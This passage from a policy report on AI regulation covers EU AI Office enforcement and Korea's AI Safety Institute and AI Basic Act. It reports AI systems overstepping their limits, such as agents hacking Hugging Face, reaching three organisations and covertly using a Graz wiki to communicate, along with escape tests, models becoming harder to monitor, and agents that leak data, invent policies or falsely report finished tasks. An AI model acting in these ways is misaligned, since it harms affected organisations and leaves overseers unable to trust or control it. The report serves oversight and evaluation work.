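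A company's chance of getting a letter therefore depended on how much it had already told the Office as well as on how dangerous its models were. This is a sensible way to use a small staff, and it gives developers a reason to share information early. But it makes the August list a poor guide to which developers worried the Office most.

### A "simple" request

The letters were titled "Simple request for information". Under EU competition law, the Commission can fine a company for giving a misleading answer to a simple request, but not for failing to answer. It can fine a company for either if it makes the request by formal decision.

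The AI Act does not draw this distinction as clearly. Article 91 mentions only requests, and Article 101 allows a fine for ignoring one. Euractiv nevertheless described two stages. If a company does not answer, the Commission can send a new request, and the company risks a fine if it ignores that one too. The Office seems to be following the older practice of warning companies before they risk a fine for not answering.

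A company risks more by giving a wrong answer than a late one. Supplying incorrect, incomplete or misleading information can lead to a fine as large as the fine for breaking the model rules, so a company that hides weak safeguards could be fined for both the answer and the safeguards.

Each request must set a deadline, but public accounts of the August letters do not mention one. The European Commission's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act* (2026), the July regulation that also defines access to models, sets no standard period for requests. When setting a deadline, the Commission has to weigh the efficiency of the investigation against the company's right to be heard. It can grant more time if the company gives good reasons before the deadline.

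The regulation also requires companies to send documents electronically with a qualified electronic signature. If a file is unusable or contains a virus, the Commission treats it as not received, but gives the company a chance to correct the problem. With dozens of companies replying, tracking these submissions is a substantial job for the Office's paralegals and operations specialists.

### Which profession does what

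The Commission has published job descriptions for its case teams but has not said who drafted the August letters or how many people are reading the replies. The job descriptions and the questions in the letters give a fair idea of how the work is divided, but this is still an inference.

When the Office asks whether a model can break out of the environment it runs in, a legal officer has to connect the question to a duty in the Act, such as Article 55's duty to assess and reduce systemic risks, because the request must state its legal basis and purpose. A technology specialist has to make sure the answer will be useful. A company will say yes if asked only whether a test environment is secure, but it has to produce records that somebody can check if asked which outside connections the environment allows, who can change them and what the logs record about attempts to get out.

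Reading those records takes technical judgement too. If a company reports that 100 attempts to make a model escape all failed, the true escape rate could still be as high as 3%. This figure comes from a common statistical rule of thumb, which divides three by the number of attempts to get an upper limit at 95% confidence. It assumes that the attempts were independent and resembled real use. At a 3% rate, a company that runs 10,000 test sessions a month would have about 300 escapes. A specialist would probably ask for many more attempts, or for attempts by someone with a stronger interest in finding a way out.

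Lawyers then have to judge whether the records show a breach. Article 55 requires developers to assess and reduce risks, not to prevent every incident, so an escape does not prove that a company broke the law. A company that never tested for incidents may have broken it even if none occurred. The lawyers depend on technical colleagues to tell them what a careful developer would have tested at the time. Senior officials decide whether to accept the company's answer, ask again or evaluate the model. Policy staff can advise them on priorities and on how other governments are likely to react.

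The copyright letters initially need less engineering expertise. Anyone can see that a company has not published its training-data summary, so a paralegal could have drawn up much of the list of recipients. This may be how the Office wrote to more than 30 companies within three weeks. Once the summaries exist, the Office will need engineers to judge whether they are complete.

More is known about the outside help available to the Office. By 10 September the cybersecurity agency ENISA had access to Anthropic's Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and was testing both, according to Cornelißen. The Scientific Panel held a special meeting on 9 October about models escaping human control, the difficulty of monitoring them, and recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help build their successors. The European Commission's *AI Scientific Panel* page lists these subjects but not the experts'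 advice.

### Complaints and whistleblowers

Customers and employees may know things that a company leaves out of its reply. When its enforcement powers began, the Commission opened three channels for them, which 高 (2026), in *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*, described for the Chinese business news service Yicai:

- a complaint tool with which any person or organisation can report a suspected breach in the areas that the Office alone supervises, under Article 85;
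- a channel for downstream providers, the companies that build products on somebody else's model, to complain about such things as poor technical documentation, copyright policy or cybersecurity;
- a confidential whistleblower tool for people who work with AI developers.

The Commission also reserves the right to interview a company's staff during an investigation, according to ABC News' *EU to crack down on AI deepfakes, illicit imagery and hacking* (2026).

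If a downstream provider's complaint led the Commission to open proceedings, the Commission must hear the provider's views before closing the case. The implementing regulation does not give this right to members of the public or whistleblowers.

Whistleblowers may be the most useful source. A request under Article 91 has to specify the information the Commission wants, which is hard when nobody outside the company knows a document exists. An employee who mentions an abandoned test or an internal warning tells the Office what to ask for. However, a confidential reporting tool offers only limited protection. If five engineers saw a test result and the Office asks for exactly that result, the company can guess where the tip came from. To hide the source, case teams will sometimes have to word a request more broadly than they would like.

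### The requests to OpenAI and Anthropic

In October the Commission demanded information from OpenAI and Anthropic about incidents that summer, according to dpa-AFX's *KI-Angriffe* (9 October 2026). An OpenAI agent had hacked Hugging Face, and an Anthropic model had gained access to three other organisations. Constantin, citing Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026), wrote that both companies had already handed over documents voluntarily, but that the Office judged these insufficient.

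The Commission asked how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU, and how the companies had since changed their risk assessment, security and safety practices. According to a news report that Uuk summarised in November, it also asked about reports that new models are becoming technically harder to monitor. The Scientific Panel had discussed the same problem at its October meeting. The panel's advice may have shaped the question, but the Commission has not said so.

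Both companies have replied. On 4 December Bloomberg reported that the Commission was preparing formal investigations of both, which could open that month or in January. A spokesperson said only that the Commission had sent requests for information and was assessing the replies (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*). As of 6 December the Commission had announced neither formal proceedings nor fines.

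A legal problem may delay these cases more than any lack of evidence. The Act exempts research activities, and both incidents happened during testing, so some lawyers doubt that it covers them. Bloomberg's sources said that the incidents could still count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research. The News International's *Is Europe ready for rogue AI?* (2026) reported that Virkkunen has insisted the Act is adequate for dealing with rogue agents. She was answering a political question, however, and the EU's Court of Justice would have the final say on whether the Act covers the incidents.

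Whether the exemption applies may depend on which version of the model was running and how closely it resembled the commercial product. Lawyers need those facts before they can argue the point, because the exemption looks stronger for an experimental model that never left the laboratory than for one the company was already selling.

### From a reply to a fine

Under its implementing regulation, the European Commission can use its investigative powers, including requests for information and model evaluations, before it opens formal proceedings. Opening proceedings means that it is considering a fine, not that it has found a breach.

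The company can ask to see the file only once it has the Commission's preliminary findings. It then receives the documents that the findings mention, but the Commission normally limits full access to outside lawyers, economists and technical experts whom the company has named in advance. The company therefore has to hire its own mixed team from outside.

When the Commission finds no grounds for a fine, it closes the case by a formal decision. It can reopen the case on several grounds:

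- its decision relied on incomplete, incorrect or misleading information;
- the measures it requested did not work;
- the company broke a binding commitment;
- the systemic risks of the model have changed significantly.

The last of these suits AI because an update can give a model new abilities within months. It also gives the technical staff a reason to keep watching a model after the lawyers have finished their work on it.

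The Commission has five years from the end of a breach to impose a fine, but each investigative step, including a request for information, restarts that period. If a breach ended on 1 September 2026 and the Commission sent a request about it on 9 October, it would have until October 2031. Further requests could extend the deadline, but not past September 2036, because the total may not exceed ten years, excluding time spent in court. A request therefore gives the Commission more time even if the reply is useless, which gives a small office some freedom to choose which cases to pursue first.

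### Criticism of the pace

Brando Benifei, the European Parliament's rapporteur for the AI Act, complained that the EU had learned of the Hugging Face breach from a company blog post. 高 reports that he urged the Office to use its powers more actively. The complaint is a little unfair on enforcement, since the Commission could not yet compel anybody in July. But the Office does depend on developers to report their own incidents promptly, which is a weakness in the system.

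The same concern arose after OpenAI confirmed on 5 September that its agents had used a wiki in the Austrian city of Graz as a message board. Two days later, the Commission said it had received an incident report. Article 55 requires developers to report serious incidents "without undue delay", and OpenAI's leadership had reportedly known for weeks. Cornelißen wrote that Regnier would not say when the report had arrived, so outsiders could not judge whether OpenAI had met the requirement or whether the Office had reacted quickly.

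Other critics blame a lack of resources. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* reports that the think tank Pour Demain found the Office's planned staff and budget inadequate for the enforcement work ahead and called for at least 160 staff.

The Commission has responded that enforcement is already under way. On 11 September Regnier said the Act was "not just a set of rules on paper anymore." He told developers it was "high time" to get their advanced models under control and added that the Commission could recall a model in extreme cases. Cornelißen thought the Commission had not previously mentioned recalls publicly in connection with specific incidents.

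The dates only partly support the critics. The Office sent its first letters 22 days after it gained the power to do so, and it took about ten weeks to send formal questions to the two companies with the most prominent incidents. That is fairly quick for an authority that must be able to defend each step in court. The stronger complaint is that outsiders cannot tell whether the letters have made any developer safer, because the Commission has described its questions only in outline and has not said what it learned from the answers.

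Independently checking the answers would require evaluating the models. In the European Commission's *Call for participants*, the Office asks outside specialists for advice on "embedded evaluations" of models with systemic risk. This suggests that the Office is at least preparing for more demanding tests.

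## Korea's AI Safety Institute: mandate, staff and testing

South Korea opened its AI Safety Institute on 27 November 2024 in Pangyo, a technology district south of Seoul. The Ministry of Science and ICT put it inside the Electronics and Telecommunications Research Institute (ETRI), a state laboratory that lent the institute its first staff and still handles its recruitment. The institute's staff test AI models, develop methods for testing them, and advise the government and Korean companies. Unlike the EU AI Office, the institute has no power to demand documents, fine companies or withdraw models.

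### Legal basis

The institute had been operating for almost 14 months when the AI Basic Act gave it a legal basis. The National Assembly passed the Act on 26 December 2024, a month after the institute opened, according to OECD's *인공지능안전연구소*, and the Act took effect on 22 January 2026. CSET's *Framework Act on the Development of Artificial Intelligence and Establishment of Trust* (2025), an English translation from a research centre at Georgetown University, introduces the Act as establishing the institute, although the institute was already open when the Act passed.

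As passed, Article 12 allows the science minister to run the institute to protect people's lives, health and property from the risks of AI. The tasks it lists are mostly research: analysing risks, studying policy, developing evaluation criteria and methods, working on safety technology and standards, and cooperating with other countries. The article does not entitle the institute to obtain a model or inspect a company.

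The Act has separate articles on investigations, fines and an AI Policy Center, according to its table of contents (Korea Legislation Research Institute, 2026). The center opened at another public agency in June 2026 to support policy-making and legal reform, according to *인공지능정책센터 출범* (강, 2026). In Korea, several bodies therefore divide the work that the EU gives to one directorate.

### "Not a regulatory agency"

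The institute's first director, Kim Myung-joo, is a computer scientist who has worked on security and digital ethics for more than 30 years. On opening day he told reporters, "We will be a collaborative institution, not a regulatory agency." According to Asia Business Daily, he also promised to make sure Korean AI companies would meet no obstacles when they expanded abroad. The *AISI Leadership* page on the institute's website compares the institute to a sherpa who leads the way along a safe path.

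According to Korea AISI's *Creating a Better Future with Safe and Trustworthy AI*, the institute's official aims include making Korean AI companies more competitive and helping them expand globally, along with strengthening international safety standards. Its support for companies includes advice on foreign evaluations, certificates and regulations.

Kim described the role in much the same way two years later, in an interview with the news site ZDNet Korea. He said the institute assesses a model's risks and supplies evidence, but neither permits nor stops its release. Companies and the government then decide whether to release the model or restrict some of its functions (김, 2026, in *김명주 AI안전연구소장 "AI 위험은 이제 시작, 쓰지 않은 사람도 피해자 된다"*).

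The two aims can support each other, since a Korean company that wants to sell in Europe needs credible evidence that its model is safe. But they can also conflict, as enforcement and promotion can at the AI Office. The conflict is arguably sharper in Korea because the science ministry leads a project to develop Korean AI models and also oversees the laboratory that hosts the institute evaluating their safety.

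### Three research sections

Korea AISI's *Organization* shows three research sections under the director, plus a support section.

Staff in the policy and international section study other countries' rules, contribute to the safety and trust subcommittee of the National AI Committee, and help draft and review the texts of international AI summits. According to Korea AISI's *AI Safety Policy*, they also advise companies, assess how AI affects jobs and the environment, and look for weaknesses that AI creates in national infrastructure.

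The framework section carries out the evaluations. It decides which risks need national attention, then develops indicators, datasets and software to test for them. Korea AISI's *AI Safety Assessment* gives two examples of such risks: models that could help someone make chemical or biological weapons, and models that could evade human oversight by deceiving people or copying themselves without permission. A third section does more fundamental research on AI safety.

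Unlike the AI Office, the institute has not described anything like a case team. Its policy researchers and engineers work in separate sections, though the evaluation staff include one person who covers law and norms. The institute has less need for a case team because it does not have to turn test results into decisions that can withstand a court challenge. But it does need people who can explain to a ministry what a result means under Korean law, and few of its staff clearly have that background.

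### Legal and policy expertise

The institute looks for policy skills more than legal ones. In *AISI Career*, it asks for experience in writing policies and guidelines for trustworthy AI, or in research on AI ethics. The technical requirements are longer and more specific, and include testing language models, breaking through their safeguards, and assessing safety-critical systems in fields such as nuclear power and health care. The page does not list a law degree or experience of investigations, both of which the AI Office looks for in its legal officers.

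Some of the policy staff came from the Software Policy & Research Institute, another public research body. Two researchers listed as its staff in *A Comprehensive Review on AI Risks and Cases* are listed as staff of the AI Safety Institute in *Definition and Scope of AI Safety*. The first paper reviews types of AI risk, and the second sets out what "AI safety" covers and how it differs from related ideas such as trustworthiness and ethics. Classifying risks is also one of the AI Safety Institute's tasks, so these researchers arrived with relevant experience.

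The institute also gets expertise from a consortium of 24 companies, universities and research bodies, which signed a memorandum of understanding with it on opening day. According to Asia Business Daily's *Global Solidarity and Public-Private Cooperation Hub*, the agreement covers safety frameworks, technical cooperation and policy research, including how Korea should respond to international rules. Korea AISI's *Collaboration* describes the institute as a national hub through which members can share people, technology and infrastructure.

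The Korean edition of the *International AI Safety Report*, a survey of research on AI risks, is a small example of this. The institute's experts translated it, and consortium members added material on Korean law and technology (Korea AISI, 2026, *2025년 국제 인공지능 안전 보고서 한국어 버전 공개*). This is an easy way to add legal knowledge to a publication, but it would be less suitable for a confidential evaluation, because a consortium member may compete with the company whose model the institute is testing.

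### Staff

The institute started with eight people, all seconded from ETRI. Asia Business Daily reported that the institute planned to have 18 by January 2025 and about 30 eventually. The British institute already had about 130 at the time, and reportedly paid salaries of up to 200 million won a year.

It is unclear whether the Korean institute ever reached 30 staff. In September 2026, the science ministry and the institute gave staff figures to Lee Jeong-heon, a member of the National Assembly's science committee. The figures showed seven people in the evaluation office, one of whom dealt with law and norms, leaving six to do the technical work (김, 2026, *AI 위험 검증 강화하는 주요국…韓 안전 평가 인력 6명뿐*). The published figures gave no total for the institute.

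These six people run the models themselves to test whether a model can help with hacking, whether it gives out dangerous biological information, and whether someone can get around its safeguards. Each of these subjects could occupy a specialist full-time. Kim has said that a person who can judge whether a model helps to make dangerous chemicals may know nothing about how it makes teenagers addicted.

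Lee blames part of the shortage on the institute's place inside ETRI, which he thinks makes it harder to recruit specialists and to evaluate models independently. He wants the AI Basic Act amended to give the institute legal independence and control over its budget and appointments. The Commission's staff rules cause a similar problem for the AI Office.

### Six evaluators against 200

The 이데일리 headline *AI 안전 평가 인력 英 200명·美 34명…한국은 고작 ‘6명’* (2026) used Lee's figures to compare 200 evaluators in Britain and 34 in the United States with "a mere" six in Korea.

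The British figure of about 200 covers the whole institute, including managers, policy staff and administrators, while the Korean figure of six covers only the technical staff of one office. 김 also puts Britain's technical staff at more than 100, a fairer comparison that makes the ratio about 17 to one instead of 33 to one. Even this may overstate the gap, because the six do not include the scientists in the Korean institute's separate research section.

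The American and Japanese figures cover "related" staff, without a breakdown by profession. The table shows what Lee's office and the British institute reported.

| Country | Staff in 2026 | People counted | Planned staff | Budget in won |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| South Korea | 6 | Technical staff of the evaluation office | not given | 8.9 billion |
| United Kingdom | about 200 | Whole institute, over 100 of them technical | not given | about 121.6 billion |
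| United States | 34 | Related staff | 80 | about 23.2 billion |
| Japan | 31 | Related staff | 60 in 2026, later 200 | over 80 billion |

The budgets are easier to compare, though Japan's includes a supplementary budget and may cover more than its institute. Britain spends almost 14 times as much as Korea, and the United States about two and a half times as much. Korea's wider spending on AI safety is also modest. The science ministry plans to spend less than 30 billion won on AI safety and trust in 2027 (박, 2026, *AI 침해·해킹 지속되는데…안전 예산, 성능·인프라와 224배 격차*).

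The institute also has limited computing power. It uses five servers with graphics processors, the chips that run AI models, and rents two of the five from a commercial cloud. Lee's office argued that this was not enough to test models with trillions of parameters, or models without safeguards. The British institute has priority access to national computing resources worth £1.5 billion.

A rough calculation supports the first concern. A common type of server has eight processors with 80 gigabytes of memory each, or 640 gigabytes in all. A model with one trillion parameters needs about 1,000 gigabytes if each parameter takes one byte, so a single copy would occupy two such servers. The institute's servers may have more memory, but evaluators also need to run many tests at once.

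The institute's shortage of processors matters most for open-weight models, which anybody can download and run. When a company offers a model only through the internet, the company's computers do most of the computing, so the institute needs permission to test the model more than it needs processors.

Despite these qualifications, Korea clearly has far fewer evaluators than Britain. The other countries' teams are also growing. If the United States and Japan expand as planned, Korea will fall further behind unless it enlarges its evaluation office.

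### Forty-two evaluations and one public result

The institute evaluated 42 Korean and foreign models between January 2025 and April 2026, or two to three a month. If its team was no larger then than in September 2026, it cannot have studied most of them in much depth. Standard tests that staff can repeat on every model would fit that pace better than spending months searching one model for unusual weaknesses.

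Outsiders could not judge the quality of this work because the institute published hardly any results. In May 2026 it listed the 42 models it had tested and the types of test it had used, but released no scores. 이 (2026), in *'깜깜이' 평가 벗는다*, reported that this secrecy had made some people question what the institute was achieving. Industry observers thought it was reluctant to reveal how far Korean models were behind those of the big American companies.

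Korea's AI Safety Institute tested Kanana Essence 1.5, a model from the Korean internet company Kakao. It worked with the Telecommunications Technology Association, a Korean standards and testing body, and used evaluation tools developed in Korea. In December 2025 the science ministry announced that Kanana had scored higher than Meta's Llama 3.1 and Mistral's Mistral 0.3 on various safety benchmarks (MLex, 2025, *South Korea conducts first AI-model safety evaluation in bid to develop expertise*).

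This is weak evidence of Kanana's safety. Both foreign models came out in 2024, and their developers had released newer ones by the time of the announcement. Kakao's model did better than they did on these tests, but that does not show it was safe enough for any particular use. The ministry used the result mainly to show that Korea could carry out such an evaluation, which was a reasonable aim for a first attempt. The choice of a Korean model that did well also fits the industry's suspicion about which results the institute was willing to publish.

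Local testing has an advantage because a model can behave differently in Korean and English. A company may have trained it to refuse a dangerous request in English without checking a Korean version that uses local slang. Korean users then learn too little from foreign test scores, so the institute has built its own Korean-language test data.

In June 2026 Kim promised to publish as much as possible of future evaluations unless the company objected, though the institute might hide a model's name if asked. This is an improvement, but it lets the companies with the worst results keep them secret. A regulator could publish such results over a company's objection if the law allowed it, but the institute depends on the same companies to cooperate with its next test.

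Defending the institute's record, the ministry told Money Today that governments very rarely publish evaluations of commercial models, and that Britain had done so only in two joint projects with the United States (*Can't verify safety before launch?*, 2026). This comparison looks too favourable to Korea. The same article describes a British report on an OpenAI model, and in July 2026 the American institute's successor, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), tested GLM-5.2, a model from the Chinese company Z.ai. 김 cites that test as an example of how the United States publishes its results.

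### Testing agents with Singapore

The institute's most informative published work is an evaluation of AI agents, conducted jointly with its counterpart in Singapore. These agents carry out tasks themselves with tools such as email or a web browser. The two institutes tested whether an agent would leak sensitive data while doing ordinary work, with nobody trying to trick it.

They gave three agents 12 routine tasks, such as helping a new employee get started, answering customers and finding information on websites. According to Singapore AISI and Korea AISI (2026), the tasks covered five kinds of risk. An agent might:

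- fail to recognise that something is sensitive, such as a password;
- forget who will read a message, for example by sending internal information to an outsider;
- ignore the organisation's data policy;
- look up or pass on more data than the task requires;
- go beyond the files and systems it has permission to use.

Suppose a manager asks an agent to introduce a new employee to a supplier. The agent opens the personnel file and sends a polite email with the right name and starting date, but also includes the employee's salary. The agent has leaked data, yet it would get full marks on a test that only checks whether the supplier got an introduction.

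Both institutes used the same scenarios but ran them in separate test environments. A language model then judged each run against criteria written for that task, some for correctness and others for safety. Automatic judges can assess hundreds of runs, but their verdicts may differ from those of human judges on what is acceptable in a particular situation. Testing the method was one purpose of the exercise, and using two environments helped show whether a result depended on one laboratory's set-up.

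None of the agents completed every task correctly and safely. *Agents that complete the task can still leak*, an article by the AI company TinyFish, reports 660 runs. The best agent met about 85% of the correctness criteria and 84% of the safety criteria on average, but only 40% of its runs, and none of the worst agent's, were entirely correct and safe.

Multiplying probabilities helps explain the difference between 84% and 40%. If a task has five independent criteria and an agent has an 84% chance of meeting each one, its chance of meeting all five is 0.84⁵, or about 42%. Real criteria are not independent, and their number varies by task, but the example shows how a good average can hide a high rate of failure. A single failure, such as leaking a customer's data, can cause harm even if the agent meets every other criterion.

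Some failures happened even though the agent had explicit instructions on handling data. Agents made up policies when they could not find the real ones, and some reported that a task was finished when they had not used the tool it required. Such reports are a particular problem for a company that relies on them to check an agent's work.

Singapore AISI's *Testing AI Agents for Data Leakage Risks in Realistic Tasks* gave a first account of the tests in January 2026, and the detailed report followed in June. The report identifies the models only as A, B and C, so companies cannot use it to choose a safer product, and outsiders cannot check whether the developers fixed the problems. It is more useful to other evaluators, who can reuse the tasks and scoring method. Singapore AISI concluded that completing a task correctly is not enough to show that an agent is safe.

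Kim similarly told ZDNet Korea that his institute learns little about what an agent will do by asking a model fixed questions. He said evaluators have to watch the agent use several tools in a virtual environment until it finishes. In a cyberattack test, they follow the agent as it finds a weakness, enters a system and reaches its target. Such tests take longer and evaluators have to repeat them, so the institute needs more staff and computing power. When the newspaper ETNews visited in the autumn of 2026, the institute demonstrated an evaluation platform, and its tests covered cybersecurity, national security and the behaviour of autonomous agents (정, 2026, in *AI도 '스트레스 테스트' 한다……한국의 'AI 안전 시험장' 가보니*).

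### Access to unreleased models

The science ministry told Money Today in August 2026 that none of the 42 evaluations took place before the model's release. Korea had no legal or institutional channel for the institute to receive a model early, so people could already be using a model by the time the institute found a dangerous ability in it.

Kim nevertheless counts testing before release among the institute's main achievements. In his November interview, he mentioned its safety evaluation of the government's Korean models and its tests for Kakao and the National Assembly before they used AI. The two accounts are compatible if Kim meant testing before an organisation starts using a model, possibly long after its release. Such a test can help protect the National Assembly's staff, but it cannot stop a hacker from misusing a copy of the model downloaded months earlier.

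Supporters of a purely cooperative institute can point to Britain and the United States. OpenAI gave its latest model to the British institute before release, though the institute had no power to compel it, so such a power is not always necessary. The institute let the model attack a simulated company network with 32 stages, and in two of ten attempts the model completed an attack that would take human experts about 20 hours. Five companies (OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI) take part in similar tests by CAISI. In August the White House discussed giving government evaluators up to 30 days with the riskiest closed models before release.

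Both countries have advantages that Korea lacks, though. American companies have strong reasons to cooperate with their own government. The British institute has more than 100 technical staff and has tested advanced models since November 2023, so it can tell developers things their own teams may have missed. Kim considers Britain the leader in evaluation. Korea's team of six has less to offer developers in return for access to an unreleased model.

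Korea has tried to improve its position through agreements. The ministry signed one with Google DeepMind in April 2026 and another with Anthropic on 18 June. The institute signed its own with OpenAI on 17 June, agreeing to share evaluation methods and jointly use the institute's Korean test data. The plans with Anthropic include trying to break the safeguards of AI agents and assessing misuse in Korean. According to 이, the agreements cover joint work and sharing knowledge, but do not give the institute a right to see each new model before release.

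Access to models was still a problem in November. Kim listed it as a remaining task and remarked that companies do not grant access just because evaluators want it. He wants to secure it through diplomacy and changes to the system, while improving the institute's skills.

The argument for a legal power to demand access to models is that a company has good reason to refuse if it suspects a serious problem or is racing a competitor to release, while a company with a safe model has little to lose by showing it. In August 2026, ten members of the National Assembly led by Kim Sung-won proposed a bill that would let the state designate and manage high-risk models that threaten national security or public safety, according to *고위험 AI 관리부터 생성물 표시 완화까지…올 1월 시행 'AI기본법' 개정안 10여건* (안, 2026). Depending on the details, such a power could give the government a basis for demanding access.

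Opponents of compulsion also have some practical arguments. Foreign developers might release their models later in Korea, or not at all, if the conditions were much stricter than elsewhere. Companies might also hand over only what the law required and stop the informal exchanges from which evaluators learn how a model works. An office with six testers and five servers could make only limited use of a right to test every advanced model.

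Korea could give a ministry the power to require access and let the institute do the testing. The institute would then remain a scientific body, as Kim wants, and a company that refused access would have to deal with the ministry. The separation would be incomplete, because companies would know that the test results could lead to a government decision. Still, the change would address the main weakness of the present arrangement, which is that companies decide what the institute may see before release.

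Kim also hopes that demand for neutral evaluators will grow. The United States and China are unlikely to let each other inspect their most important AI systems, and he has offered Korea as a third country that could inspect them. He called this a hope for now, and acknowledged that Korea would first need better AI technology and evaluation skills (김, 2026, in *AI 위험 검증하는 나라로…韓, '제3자 평가국' 노린다*). Joint tests through the network of safety institutes are more realistic. In August Kim told the British coordinators that Korea would participate actively, and in September OpenAI proposed using the network to share results and agree on common criteria.

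### What the director asks for

Besides access to models, Kim has asked the government for a test facility cut off from outside networks. Korean companies would share it, and the institute would provide the hardware and evaluation tools. The isolation is meant to keep an agent that misbehaves during a test from damaging other systems. Smaller companies would probably benefit most, since few can afford their own facility.

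He also wants investigators to have access to logs, the records of what instructions an agent received and what it did. Without them, nobody can tell whether an accident came from the user's instructions or the agent's own mistake. He proposes procedures for reporting accidents abroad that harm people in Korea and for cooperating on investigations. The request for logs is somewhat at odds with the institute's purely scientific role, because a company that fears a lawsuit may not hand them over voluntarily, so somebody would need the power to demand them.

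Kim does not think the institute can carry out every safety evaluation, and would like specialised private companies to take over particular fields with its help. He also wants other countries to recognise Korean results, so that companies do not have to repeat similar tests in each market. Foreign authorities will presumably want to see how the institute reached its results, which is another reason for it to publish more of them.

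The institute is also starting to collect reports from the public. On 12 November 2026, it and the ministry launched a group of 80 volunteers who report errors and dangerous behaviour by AI. The institute checks their reports, uses them in its research and passes them on to the companies concerned. A portal for everyone else could open in early 2027. It will give users information or refer them to the responsible authority, since the institute cannot order companies to fix problems.

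## Who applies the AI law in Korea

The Ministry of Science and ICT applies South Korea's AI Basic Act. It writes the detailed rules, inspects companies, orders them to correct breaches and can fine them. The ministry does most of this legal work, and the National Information Society Agency (NIA), a public agency that looks after the rules on high-impact AI, does some of it. The AI Safety Institute only supplies technical evidence.

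| Body | Main tasks | Published staff figures |
|---|---|---|
| Ministry of Science and ICT | Detailed rules, inspections, orders, fines | 45 on AI policy (April 2025) |
| National AI Strategy Committee | National policy, coordination between ministries | none found |
| AI Policy Center | Support for policy-making and legal reform | none found |
| NIA | Guidance and impact assessments for high-impact AI, preparing a system of checks | 8, all with other jobs (October 2026) |
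| AI Safety Institute | Testing and research | 7 in the evaluation office (September 2026) |

The president chairs the National AI Strategy Committee. *South Korea’s AI Basic Act* (Lee, 2026) reports that the committee began work in September 2025 and agreed on an action plan with 99 tasks the following February. In November 2026 it adopted a framework for future AI legislation, according to *기본법 우선 등 'AI 입법 프레임워크' 나왔다…AI전략위, 7개 TF 신설* (박, 2026). The current National Assembly had received 477 bills mentioning AI in about 29 months, compared with 170 in the previous assembly's four years. The framework favours amending the AI Basic Act or other existing laws over passing new ones, which would keep the science ministry in the central role. The AI Policy Center opened only in June 2026, too late to help with the first set of detailed rules.

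### Duties and the threshold

The Act regulates three kinds of AI. Companies that offer generative AI must tell users so in advance and label what it produces. Companies that offer high-impact AI must also manage its risks, explain its results, provide for human supervision and keep records. Developers of the most powerful systems, which the government calls "high-performance" AI, have separate safety duties.

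As the news agency Newsis explained in September 2026, these safety duties apply only to a system that meets three criteria:

- its training took at least 10²⁶ arithmetic operations in total;
- it uses the most advanced technology;
- it could seriously endanger fundamental rights.

The developer then has to identify, assess and reduce the system's risks and monitor it continuously. It must also report the results to the ministry, according to the law firm Cooley.

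Korea's computing threshold is ten times the EU's. By the usual rule of thumb, training a model with 1 trillion parameters on 15 trillion tokens takes 9 × 10²⁵ operations, which is nine times the EU threshold but just under the Korean one. Lee gives the Korean figure in operations per second, a measure of computer speed, but the threshold counts the total operations used in training. A developer whose system exceeds the threshold can still argue that it does not meet the other two criteria, both of which leave a lot to the ministry's judgement.

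When the Act took effect in January 2026, the government believed that no model in Korea or abroad met the criteria, according to *South Korea sets AI safety rules, first in world* (Jie, 2026). If that were still true, the most demanding part of the law would apply to nobody.

The ministry read the rules on high-impact AI almost as narrowly. The Act's definition, in CSET's translation, covers systems that could significantly affect life, safety or fundamental rights in areas including energy, drinking water, policing, transport and the assessment of schoolchildren. Jie reported that the government applied the term to fully automated systems and thought no service in Korea qualified, though the definition does not mention full automation. A hospital program that ranks patients for a doctor to review could therefore be high-impact under the Act's text but not under the ministry's reading.

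Companies can ask the ministry to decide whether their product is high-impact. The newspaper ETNews reported that the ministry's help desk had received 461 online queries by September 2026, 212 of them about the transparency rules. It also reported that companies were still confused about the high-impact criteria. The ministry is revising its guideline on high-impact AI. It aims to finish in January 2027, or by mid-2027 at the latest, according to the newspaper Seoul Shinmun.

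### Fines and the grace period

The maximum fine is 30 million won, or about $20,000. Cooley lists the main grounds for a fine: failing to tell users about AI, failing to appoint a representative in Korea, refusing an inspection, and disobeying a corrective order. Breaking the safety duties for high-performance AI is not on that list, so a developer that never assessed its model's risks would apparently face a fine only after ignoring an order to assess them. Jie says the government generally issues corrective orders first and fines only companies that ignore them.

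A fine of 30 million won would matter little to a large developer. A foreign company without a Korean office must appoint a representative if, for example, its yearly revenue reaches 1 trillion won. For a company of that size, that fine would be 0.003% of revenue. The EU's maximum of 3% would be 30 billion won, a thousand times as much.

The ministry can also suspend a service that threatens safety, which could cost a company far more than the Act's fines. But the Act has no criminal penalties, and the fine for defying a suspension order is also small. The order works mainly because a company with many Korean customers would not want an open dispute with the government.

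The ministry announced a grace period of at least a year from 22 January 2026, during which it generally postpones inspections and fines. The International Trade Administration's *South Korea AI Basic Act*, a US government guide for exporters, mentions an exception for serious social harm, such as deaths or human-rights violations.

The grace period will end in January 2027 at the earliest, and employers want more time. On 8 December the Korea Enterprises Federation asked the government for an extension because some detailed rules, including those on the duties of high-impact AI companies, were not yet final. A developer quoted in its report said companies might build a system to provisional standards and then have to rebuild it. Start-ups have a similar complaint. ETNews cites a survey in which only 2% of 101 start-ups had a compliance plan and were preparing to carry it out. Lee opposes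 an extension and recommends enforcing the Act in phases, with higher penalties.

The employers have a good argument about high-impact AI, since it is unfair to fine a company for missing a standard that the ministry is still rewriting. The argument is weaker for high-performance AI, because only a few very large developers could be subject to those duties, and they already assess risks for other governments. With phasing, the ministry could start with these developers.

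The government had not announced a decision by 9 December. The ministry ran a study group for about eight months, with sections for legal scholars, industry and civil society, but the group did not discuss an extension. ETNews reports that the group's draft would clarify who counts as a developer, a business user or an ordinary user, and otherwise keep regulation to a minimum. For AI agents, the draft would rely on the existing law and on guidelines.

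### From a test result to an order

No test at the institute is publicly known to have led to a ministry order. Suppose the institute's evaluators find that an AI agent on sale in Korea will break into other organisations' networks if a user words the request in the right way.

The institute first hands the matter to the ministry, because it cannot restrict the agent itself. The institute can also tell the company, which may fix the problem voluntarily. That would be quickest, but it depends entirely on the company.

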